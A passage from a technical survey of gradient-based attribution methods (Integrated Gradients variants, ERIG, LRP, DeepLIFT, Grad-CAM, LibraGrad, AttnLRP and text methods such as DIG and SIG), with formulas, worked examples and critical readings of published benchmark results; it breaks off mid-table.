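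Averaging over a wide cloud flattens small bumps in the score, which weakens shadows. Murphy and Shrestha found that the shadows did not disappear, however. Most of the attribution also built up late on the path. Reveal-IG did best when the test used the sign of the attributions. With pixels ranked by positive attribution, it scored 0.234 for insertion minus deletion on ResNet-50, and the next best method, Guided IG, scored 0.104. With pixels ranked by absolute size, Blur IG scored slightly higher than Reveal-IG, at 0.199 to 0.196.

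Another test removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in the logit with the sum of the attributions. A perfect method would score 1. Reveal-IG, the new method, scored 0.08, compared with 0.036 for Guided IG and 0.02 for Integrated Gradients, so none of them predicted the change well.

One heatmap took about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.165, because each of the 50 steps needs 10 noisy images. The attributions are also less exact, because they add up to a change in the average score under noise, which differs from the score the network gave the actual photograph. Images from the early distributions consist of independent noise in every pixel, like television static, and are as far from the training data as a black image. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that their distributions ignore the correlations between pixels.

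### Dividing each step's change in score

A more radical change leaves the path alone and rewrites what happens at each step. Let $\delta f^{(k)}$ be the change in the score during step $k$, and let $w_i^{(k)}$ be the share of it that goes to feature $i$. The attribution is

$$a_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}.$$

Myana and colleagues use this form to compare three methods. The shares in Integrated Gradients are roughly proportional to the gradient $g_i$. More exactly, they are proportional to $g_i\, \Delta x_i$. *IDGI*, which stands for Important Direction Gradient Integration and dates from 2023, makes them proportional to the squared gradient. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* (ERIG), Myana and colleagues' own method, puts the squared gradients through a softmax:

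$$w_i^{\mathrm{IDGI}} = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}, \qquad w_i^{\mathrm{ERIG}} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}.$$

IDGI and ERIG compute the gradient at each image on the path, turn it into shares, multiply the shares by the change in score since the previous image, and add up the results.

These formulas solve the problem of flat stretches. In the earlier example with gradients of 5 and −5, the score did not change, so both pixels get zero attribution there. The shares always add up to 1, so the attributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$ even with only a few steps. The usual check on the number of steps therefore no longer works, because the sum is right even when the individual attributions are far off.

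The softmax in ERIG comes from a principle of maximum entropy. It divides a step's change among the features as evenly as possible while keeping the average squared gradient above a set level. A feature's squared gradient measures how strongly the score would vary if that feature changed at random by a small amount. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how even the shares are. A low temperature gives almost all of the change to the feature with the largest gradient, and a very high one makes the shares nearly equal.

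Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small input change into two parts. One comes from the network's changed response, and its bound doesn't depend on the temperature $\tau$. The other comes from the changed shares, and its bound is proportional to $1/(2\tau)$. They can't calculate the best temperature because the bounds contain constants that can't be obtained for deep networks, so they tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3.

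### What the new shares give up

We can see what these shares do from linear scores, where the correct terms are obvious. In the table below, both features go from 0 to 1, and each pair gives the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Score | Integrated Gradients | IDGI | ERIG, $\tau = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| $10x_1$ | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10.00, 0.00 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 2, −1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.73, 0.27 |

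In the first row the gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere, so ERIG's shares are $e^{1/3}/(e^{1/3} + 1)$, about 58%, and $1/(e^{1/3} + 1)$, about 42%. The second feature gets 42% of the credit although the score does not depend on it, which violates the dummy axiom. More steps would not help, because softmax shares are never exactly zero.

Multiplying the score by 10, as in the second row, nearly eliminates the error. How credit is divided therefore depends on the scale of the score and, by the same reasoning, on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. This also means that a temperature of 3 isn't comparable across models.

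In the last row, the second feature lowers the score, but IDGI and ERIG both give it positive credit because squaring its gradient removes the sign. IDGI also fails linearity here. Its separate attributions for $2x_1$ and $-x_2$ are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, which add up to the correct answer, not to $(0.8, 0.2)$.

Myana and colleagues concede that the sign of the attributions becomes coarser, though a feature can still receive a negative attribution if it has a large share in steps where the score falls. They tried to restore the sign by multiplying each share by the sign of the gradient. On ResNet101, this improved the overlap between heatmap and object from 0.162 to 0.251, but the insertion score fell from 0.489 to 0.311. The shares also no longer add up to 1, so completeness is lost.

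The paper doesn't discuss the dummy axiom, but it includes a related test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds that a program assembles from known parts. The test finds the parts whose removal changes the logit by less than 5% and checks how many of them the heatmap marks as important. ERIG did best on all three networks. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.872, compared with 0.810 for Integrated Gradients and 0.788 for IDGI. This result can be consistent with the 42%, because a part counts as important only if its attribution exceeds a certain fraction of the total, and a small amount of attribution spread over every pixel can stay below that threshold. The test therefore shows that ERIG seldom gives ignored parts a lot of attribution, but it doesn't rule out small amounts.

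### How ERIG compares in its inventors' tests

The broadest recent comparison of these methods is Myana and colleagues' evaluation of ERIG. It covers six networks on ImageNet, three of them mainly convolutional (ResNet101, EfficientNet and MobileNetV4) and three of them vision transformers (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3). All path methods used 200 steps and a black baseline. The table gives selected scores, with ResNet101 first and ViT-Base second in each cell. Overlap compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Relative instability is the largest proportional change in the heatmap under 50 small random changes to the photograph, divided by the proportional change in the photograph.

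| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395, 0.535 | 0.388, 0.649 | 0.078, 0.054 | 30.3, 20.6 |
| Guided IG | 0.381, 0.493 | 0.577, 0.795 | 0.045, 0.037 | 88.4, 20.3 |
| Blur IG | 0.310, 0.569 | 0.430, 0.654 | 0.064, 0.066 | 12.5, 7.1 |
| IDGI | 0.492, 0.692 | 0.321, 0.494 | 0.021, 0.007 | 18.7, 15.9 |
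| SmoothGrad | 0.183, 0.367 | 0.514, 0.798 | 0.129, 0.115 | 102.3, 12.5 |
| ERIG | 0.489, 0.693 | 0.327, 0.490 | 0.162, 0.120 | 1.1, 4.9 |

ERIG and IDGI perform almost equally well on insertion and deletion, and both do much better than Integrated Gradients. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG leads the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44% across these two measures and a third, which restores pixels to a blurred photograph and tracks accuracy. That lead comes from one of the 18 comparisons, insertion on MobileNetV4, where ERIG scored 0.412 and the runner-up 0.356, a lead of 16%. Without that comparison, ERIG would trail by about 0.4% on average. On a second data set, photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, it trailed by 0.40%. Squaring the gradient seems to account for the gain over Integrated Gradients, and the softmax adds almost nothing on these tests.

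The claimed gains in localisation are larger, at 28% over the next best method on ImageNet and 20% on the pet photographs, but the design of the test affects these figures. The test rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, thresholds it at 19 levels between 0.05 and 0.95, and averages the overlap with the object. IDGI puts much of its credit on a few extreme pixels, so almost no pixels pass most of the thresholds and its overlap is close to zero. Yet IDGI's heatmaps did as well as ERIG's on insertion and deletion. Overlap evidently measures something different from those two tests, and a network that relies on the background should score badly on it.

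The largest claimed improvements are in stability, where ERIG outperformed the next best method by an average factor of about 55 on ImageNet and 38 on the pet photographs. Two of the three measures behind these averages are based on the absolute change in the heatmap. ERIG and IDGI distribute the same total, but ERIG spreads it more evenly, so its individual values and their absolute changes are smaller. The relative measure in the table corrects for this. By that measure, ERIG was 1.4 to 13 times better than the next best method on the six ImageNet networks, but on the pet photographs it was the worst of the six methods for one network, ViT-B.

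An even spread of attribution scores well even on the relative measure. At an extremely high temperature, every pixel would get the same share, so the heatmap would be as stable as the score itself but wouldn't distinguish between pixels. Myana and colleagues found that their measure of noise kept improving as the temperature rose, and they warn that stability and low noise don't guarantee faithfulness. However, ERIG's good insertion scores show that the ranking of the pixels is still informative at a temperature of 3.

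All these figures come from the method's inventors, who examined the effect of the temperature on three of the six networks in the comparison, while SmoothGrad, for example, ran at its recommended settings. An independent test might find smaller differences, as comparisons between existing papers suggest. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet tests on ResNet18, Blur IG scored higher than Integrated Gradients on insertion, 0.350 to 0.256. In Myana and colleagues' tests on ResNet101, it scored lower, 0.310 to 0.395. Guided IG was better than Integrated Gradients on deletion in the first study and much worse in the second. The networks and test details differed, so both results may be correct, but a ranking from one paper is a poor guide to how the methods will rank on another network.

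Myana and colleagues also varied the baseline, though only for ERIG. They tried twelve, six of which appear here.

| Baseline | Insertion, EVA-02 | Overlap, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Overlap, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| All ones | 0.587 | 0.121 | 0.492 | 0.157 |
| Average colour | 0.591 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| Blurred | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |
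| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |

The three single-colour baselines gave similar results. Using noise as the baseline raised the insertion score on EVA-02 and lowered it on ResNet101. Gaussian noise also cut the overlap on EVA-02 by three quarters but hardly changed it on ResNet101.

The choice between a black and a white baseline matters for Integrated Gradients, even if the first three rows suggest otherwise. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit, and changing the baseline colour changes which pixels are affected. ERIG doesn't multiply by this difference, so a pixel that matches the baseline can still receive credit. A user of Integrated Gradients who suspects that dark or bright areas matter can test this by computing the heatmap once with a black baseline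 and once with a white one.

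## What changes when the backward pass itself is altered?

Integrated Gradients and most of its variants use the network's true gradients and differ in where they evaluate them. Other methods replace the derivative with another rule somewhere in the backward pass, or stop the backward pass at an inner layer. These methods usually need only one backward pass.

### What one ReLU sends back

Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ in the forward pass. When a signal $s$ arrives from the layer above in the backward pass, three methods treat it differently:

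- The plain gradient passes $s$ on if $z$ is positive.
- The *deconvolution* rule, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, passes $s$ on if $s$ is positive, whatever $z$ was.
- *Guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, passes $s$ on only if both are positive.

| Input $z$ | Signal $s$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
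|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit is active and raising it would lower the score, but both altered rules lose this information. Somani, Horsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Propagating Transparency* that guided backpropagation drops negative signals because they can make the picture noisy. The maps look sharper, but they leave out evidence against the class.

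Sundararajan and colleagues show how serious this can be with the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. At $(3, 1)$ the score is 1, and lowering $x_2$ to 0 would raise it to 2. The signal reaching $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1, so both rules give $x_2$ an attribution of zero, as they do at every other input. Guided backpropagation's maps also change little when experimenters randomise much of the network, which a later section examines.

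### LRP and DeepLIFT

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, divides up the score itself. The output unit starts with a *relevance* equal to the score, and each unit's relevance then goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If unit $j$ receives $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, the most common version, the *ε-rule*, gives input $i$

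$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, r_j,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a ReLU has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and a constant of 1. Its output is $6 - 1 + 1 = 6$. If the score is twice this output, the unit's relevance is 12, which is split according to each term's share of the sum. The first input gets $6/6$ of the relevance, or 12, the second gets $-1/6$, or −2, and the constant gets $1/6$, or 2. The total stays at 12, a property called *conservation*, but the attributions of the two inputs add up to only 10.

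*DeepLIFT*, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every unit with its value in a second forward pass, on a baseline $x'$. The output starts with the difference between the two scores, and the *Rescale rule* passes it down:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,(x_i - x'_i)}{z_j - z'_j}\, r_j.$$

DeepLIFT can attribute a change in the score to an input even where the gradient is zero. For example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2 in the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, $1/2$, instead of the ReLU's gradient at $x = 2$, which is 0. Multiplying the ratio by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the full change in the score.

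The ε-rule assigns $x$ zero relevance here, because the ReLU outputs 0 and the constant receives all the relevance. This version of LRP therefore does not avoid the saturation problem, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that both DeepLIFT and LRP do.

### When they reduce to gradient × input

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that both methods are ordinary backpropagation with a different factor at each nonlinear function $f$.

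| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Multiply the result by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP, ε-rule | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. If ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities, the ε-rule therefore gives the same attributions as gradient × input. In the example above, the gradient is $(6, -2)$, and multiplying it by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 12 and −2, which match the ε-rule's attributions. On such a network, any visible difference between the two heatmaps must come from $\varepsilon$, rounding or the display.

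The ε-rule also matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and its nonlinearities satisfy $f(0) = 0$, as ReLU and tanh do. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at 0, so at $z = 0.01$ the factor $f(z)/z$ is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP fails to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, because a few features get nearly all the attribution.

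DeepLIFT can also stand in for Integrated Gradients with a fraction of the computation. It averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. The two methods can give different results, but Ancona and colleagues found them close on most of their image and text networks. The exception was a network with multiplicative gates. They give the example of the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, for which DeepLIFT loses completeness. With a zero baseline and the input $(3, 1)$, the score rises from 0 to 2, but DeepLIFT attributes 2 to each feature, for a total of 4.

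### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to these methods is that they violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Their example compares

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

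If $x_1$ is at least 1, both inner expressions equal $x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. If $x_1$ is below 1, neither is positive, so both networks output 0. The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. At the input $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the formulas give these attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
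| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, no relevance for constants | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

In $f$, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT multiplies everything by $1/2$. In $g$, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its factor is 1, and the inner unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ adds a factor of $2/3$ for $x_1$.

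The objection clearly applies to DeepLIFT, but whether it applies to LRP depends on the version. If constants receive no share of the relevance, the two networks get different attributions, as Sundararajan and colleagues report. The ε-rule in the form given above gives both networks the same attributions, because it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network and the gradient depends only on the function. It also has the same faults as gradient × input, including attributions that sum to the wrong total.

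Defenders of LRP reply that the network's structure is useful information. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that gradient × input suffers from shattered gradients because it linearises the whole network at once, whereas LRP can use a suitable rule for each layer. The *γ-rule*, for example, multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance among the inputs. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to a unit with relevance 1. The ε-rule gives them relevances of 10 and −9. These large values nearly cancel, and they grow if the same thing happens in the next layer. With $\gamma = 1$, the γ-rule counts the contributions as 20 and −9, so the inputs get about 1.8 and −0.8.

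The γ-rule makes the map less noisy by understating the negative contribution. The result no longer equals gradient × input, so the rule also loses implementation invariance. That may be acceptable for inspecting a single network, but it makes the rule a poor basis for comparing two models, because their maps could differ even if the models always gave the same answers.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses true gradients but stops them at a late layer. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of *feature maps*, small grids that each record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $y^c$ the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

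1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Propagate the gradient of $y^c$ back to that layer and no further.
3. Average the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

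$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k\, A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The maps are coarse because late layers have few spatial positions. A ResNet50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Published heatmaps look smooth because the grid has been enlarged to the size of the image, which adds no finer information.

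Grad-CAM uses the same feature maps for every class, so only the weights make a heatmap specific to a class. Suppose one map responds to cat faces, with a value of 2 at the left of the photograph, and another responds to dog faces, with a value of 2 at the right. If the weights for "cat" are 0.8 and −0.3, the left cell gets 1.6 and the right cell gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. If the weights for "dog" are −0.2 and 0.9, only the right cell is positive, at 1.8. Late layers work well for this because their maps tend to represent whole parts of objects, whereas a map of edges would respond to both animals.

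Averaging the gradient in step 3 can highlight the wrong place. If a two-cell map has the value 1 in both cells and the gradients there are 2 and 0, the weight is 1 and both cells get the same score, although a small change in the second cell wouldn't affect the logit. *HiResCAM* instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives scores of 2 and 0. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, so the detail is no more reliable than guided backpropagation itself.

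### Three problems in transformers

Transformers contain operations for which gradient × input gives badly wrong totals. *LibraGrad* describes the problem with a property it calls *FullGrad-completeness*. A network has this property if gradient × input, plus gradient × constant for every constant in the network, adds up to the score. Convolutional networks with ReLUs have it at almost every input because they are piecewise linear, but several operations in transformers break it.

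*Attention* computes each token's new vector as a weighted average of tokens' vectors, called *values*, and the weights also depend on the input. Gradient × input counts this product of weights and values twice, as it does with the score $x_1 x_2$. The same happens in some transformers that use SwiGLU, a unit that multiplies two branches of a layer together.

**Normalisation.** *LayerNorm* subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by a positive number leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient × input attributions for each output sum to zero. For the vector $(1, 2, 3)$, the third output is 1.22, but its attributions are 0.20, −0.82 and 0.61.

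**Gated activations.** GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that many transformers use instead of ReLUs, multiply their input by a gate that depends on the same input. The gate's derivative adds a term to the gradient, which changes the sum of the attributions.

### How LibraGrad and AttnLRP repair them

Both methods change only the backward pass. LibraGrad treats some quantities as constants. In LayerNorm it fixes the standard deviation, so the vector $(1, 2, 3)$ gets attributions of −0.41, −0.82 and 2.45, which add up to the correct 1.22. In attention it fixes the weights, so gradients flow only through the values. It also fixes the gate in GELU and SiLU, and it halves the gradient in a SwiGLU product because there is no reason to credit one branch more than the other.

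Holding the gate constant in the backward pass multiplies the gradient at the activation by $f(z)/z$, the same factor as in the older LRP rule. This ratio stays finite as $z$ approaches 0 because GELU and SiLU are both zero at $z = 0$.

AttnLRP treats normalisation and activations in much the same way, but in attention it also follows the weights back to the inputs that determined them. It divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the softmax that turns attention scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$, it uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which gives

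$$r_i = x_i \Big(r'_i - s_i \sum_j r'_j\Big),$$

where $r'_j$ is the relevance of weight $j$. This could reveal why the network attended to a token, which LibraGrad's maps omit. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of AttnLRP written as the input times a modified gradient, so one backward pass is enough for this method too.

However, adding the same number to every attention score changes the relevance that the softmax rule assigns, even though the attention weights stay the same. For example, if two scores are 1 and 0, and their weights have relevance 1 and 0, the rule gives the scores relevance of about 0.27 and 0. If both scores are raised by 10, it gives them about 2.96 and −2.69. LibraGrad avoids this instability by treating the weights as constants, but it then ignores how the weights depend on the scores.

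### How well the repairs work

The paper that introduced AttnLRP tested it on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and claims that it clearly outperforms earlier methods. *LibraGrad* compares AttnLRP with other methods on seven vision transformers, using two measures. The first is a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where a higher score means the network's predictions failed sooner. The second compares heatmaps with outlines of the object in 5,000 photographs. The table gives averages over the networks, with an arrow where LibraGrad's backward pass replaces the usual one. FullGrad+ adds up gradient × input over all layers and constants.

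| Method | Deletion | Match with outline |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 → 45.1 | 39.9 → 54.8 |
| Grad-CAM+, an extended Grad-CAM | 39.8 → 46.7 | 49.0 → 56.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 → 64.2 | 43.4 → 67.9 |

With the altered backward pass, even gradient × input beats Integrated Gradients by 13 points on deletion, and it needs one pass instead of 50. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because it used only 50 steps, which is often too few. Its attributions summed to a value that differed from the score by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for plain gradient × input, so the sums had evidently not converged. More steps might narrow the gap on deletion.

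AttnLRP's results vary widely between networks. Its deletion score was 63.5 on EVA2-S, far above the 34.8 of Integrated Gradients, but 21.8 on FlexiViT-L, barely better than the 19.2 of a random order. Its average over seven networks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on another.

LibraGrad improves most scores, many by a large amount, but the claim that it improves every gradient method on every model is also too strong. On DeiT3-H it reduced Grad-CAM+'s match with the outline from 60.3 to 46.7, and on a set of medical X-rays it reduced gradient × input's deletion score from 25.5 to 21.6.

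To find out which repairs matter, the paper removed them one at a time on EVA2-S. The full method scored 71.7 for deletion.

| Repair left out | Deletion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 |
| GELU and SiLU gates | 71.6 |
| SwiGLU products | 67.0 |
| Attention | 65.2 |
| LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| Attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All | 48.0 |

Repairing LayerNorm matters most by far, and repairing the gated activations hardly matters. The repairs also interact. When LayerNorm is left unrepaired, repairing attention lowers the score from 61.2 to 49.9. Adopting only part of the method could therefore produce worse maps than a simpler mixture of rules.

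### Work since 2025

Several papers have since found gaps in LRP for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules also need to account for token positions.

Each new architecture normally needs its own set of rules, which makes LRP laborious to maintain. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by running LRP on the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps for computing gradients. Each operation distributes relevance to its inputs only after receiving it from everything that used its output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) puts LRP to practical use by applying AttnLRP's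 rules during text generation, to reduce invented content in models that process both images and text.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies cases in which LRP disagrees with the effect of removing one feature at a time. One possible source of error is the rule that splits credit for a product equally between its two factors. For the score $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) \cdot x_3$, the rule gives $x_3$ half of the credit and the other two a quarter each. If it computes $x_1 \cdot (x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets half. In both cases, removing any one of the three features brings the score to zero.

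## How are these methods applied to text and language models?

On text, gradient methods work with token embeddings, so each token gets a vector of attributions, often with hundreds or thousands of entries. Users have to turn that vector into one score.

### From a vector to one score

An example text has two tokens, "not" and "good", with two-dimensional embeddings and a zero baseline. Gradient × input multiplies each embedding by its gradient, entry by entry.

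| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.5) | (0.6, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| good | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The sum ranks "good" first, but the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) ranks "not" first, because "not" has two large effects that nearly cancel in the sum. Like absolute values in a heatmap, the norm also discards the sign.

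A less obvious fault of the norm is that it depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and adjust the network's first layer to match, every text gets the same prediction as before, but the products become (−0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0). Their sums are still 0.1 and 0.5, but both norms are now 0.5, so the norm no longer gives a ranking. With Integrated Gradients, sums also preserve completeness. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) describes summing as the way to apply the method to text.

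When a word consists of several tokens, their scores also need to be added together. In a film review that Enguehard (2023) uses in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, the tokenizer splits "greasiest" into "gr", "ea" and "siest". Integrated Gradients ranked "gr" in the top fifth of the tokens, but not the other two. Adding the three scores gives a single score for the word that a reader can interpret.

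Sundararajan and colleagues used such attributions to inspect a network that classifies questions by answer type, such as a number, a date or yes/no. Many highlighted words matched rules people would write by hand, such as "how many" for a number. The phrase "total number" suggested a new rule. But in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

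Sundararajan and colleagues called this an undesirable correlation. It is a good early example of debugging with attributions because it suggests a specific fault that a developer can test for by changing the name and running the network again. The researchers did not report running this test, so the fault is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Zero, padding and mask baselines

For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline of zero for every embedding except those of the markers at the start and end of the sentence. These markers keep their own embeddings in the baseline, so they get no attribution.

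Many later studies use the *padding token* as the baseline. This token is added to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Enguehard objects that training doesn't adjust the padding token's embedding, so it could by chance lie close to some words and far from others. A word near it would then get little credit just because of that closeness. The same objection applies to the zero vector.

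Enguehard recommends the *mask token* instead. Models such as BERT learn to predict words that this token replaces, so training does shape its embedding and teach the model to treat it as a missing word. However, training masks only some of the words in a text, so a baseline of only mask tokens is still an off-distribution input.

Enguehard tested both tokens on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify reviews from three data sets as positive or negative. One measure was *comprehensiveness*, which is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the 20% of words with the highest attribution are removed. Replacing padding with the mask raised comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients by 47% to 187% in all nine combinations of model and data set. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of single-sentence reviews, gradient × input scored 0.112 in both sets of runs. That method has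 no baseline here, so the gain for Integrated Gradients in that case evidently came from the baseline and not from a change in the test.

Models that generate text, such as GPT-2, often have no mask token, so people use padding or the end-of-text token instead.

### Paths that stay near real words

For text, Integrated Gradients can follow a straight line between token embeddings, such as from the padding token to "good". The points between the two ends generally don't match any token, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The model therefore computes gradients at off-distribution inputs, whereas a photograph at half brightness could still be a real photograph.

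Sanyal and Ren's *Discretized Integrated Gradients* (DIG) bends the path towards real words. It starts at the word and works back to the baseline:

1. Look through the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and choose one as an *anchor*. One version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step, and another picks the neighbour with the most entries already between the word and the baseline.
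2. Keep the anchor's entries that lie between the word and the baseline. Replace each of the others with the word's own entry, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
3. Use the result as the next point on the path, then search around the anchor for another one. Repeat until the path has $m$ steps.
4. Number the points from the baseline to the word. At each one, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point, and add up the products:

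$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big).$$

For example, suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and the anchor is at (3, 2.5), with $m = 4$. The anchor's first entry lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. Its second entry is larger than 2, so $2 - 2/4 = 1.5$ replaces it, and the path goes through (3, 1.5). This point is close to a word but is not itself a word. For DistilBERT on SST2, the average distance from the path to the nearest token fell from 0.344 to about 0.23.

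Unlike in Integrated Gradients, adding steps doesn't make this sum more accurate, because a larger $m$ produces a different and longer path. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. Doing this three times cut the completeness error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the attributions did slightly worse in a test that replaces the words with the highest attributions with padding.

Sanyal and Ren report that DIG beat all the other gradient methods on every measure in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. But in their tables for BERT, another method did better on all three data sets at *sufficiency*, which measures how well the prediction holds when only the top 20% of words remain.

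Their control experiment also raises doubts about the explanation, because careful selection of nearby words accounted for only part of DIG's improvement over Integrated Gradients. Anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary still gave about 90% of the improvement for DistilBERT on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, and about 65% on a third data set, Rotten Tomatoes.

### Moving one word at a time

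Enguehard worries about a different problem. Integrated Gradients moves all the words at once, so the intermediate points can combine into a sentence with another meaning or none. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (SIG) leaves the sentence as it is and moves only the word that it is scoring. With $\bar{x}^i$ for the sentence in which the mask replaces word $i$, entry $j$ of that word's embedding receives

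$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha.$$

The method adds up the entries for each word and rescales the sums across the sentence. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST2, first with the padding baseline and then with the mask baseline.

| Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
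| Integrated Gradients | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.235 → 0.345 |
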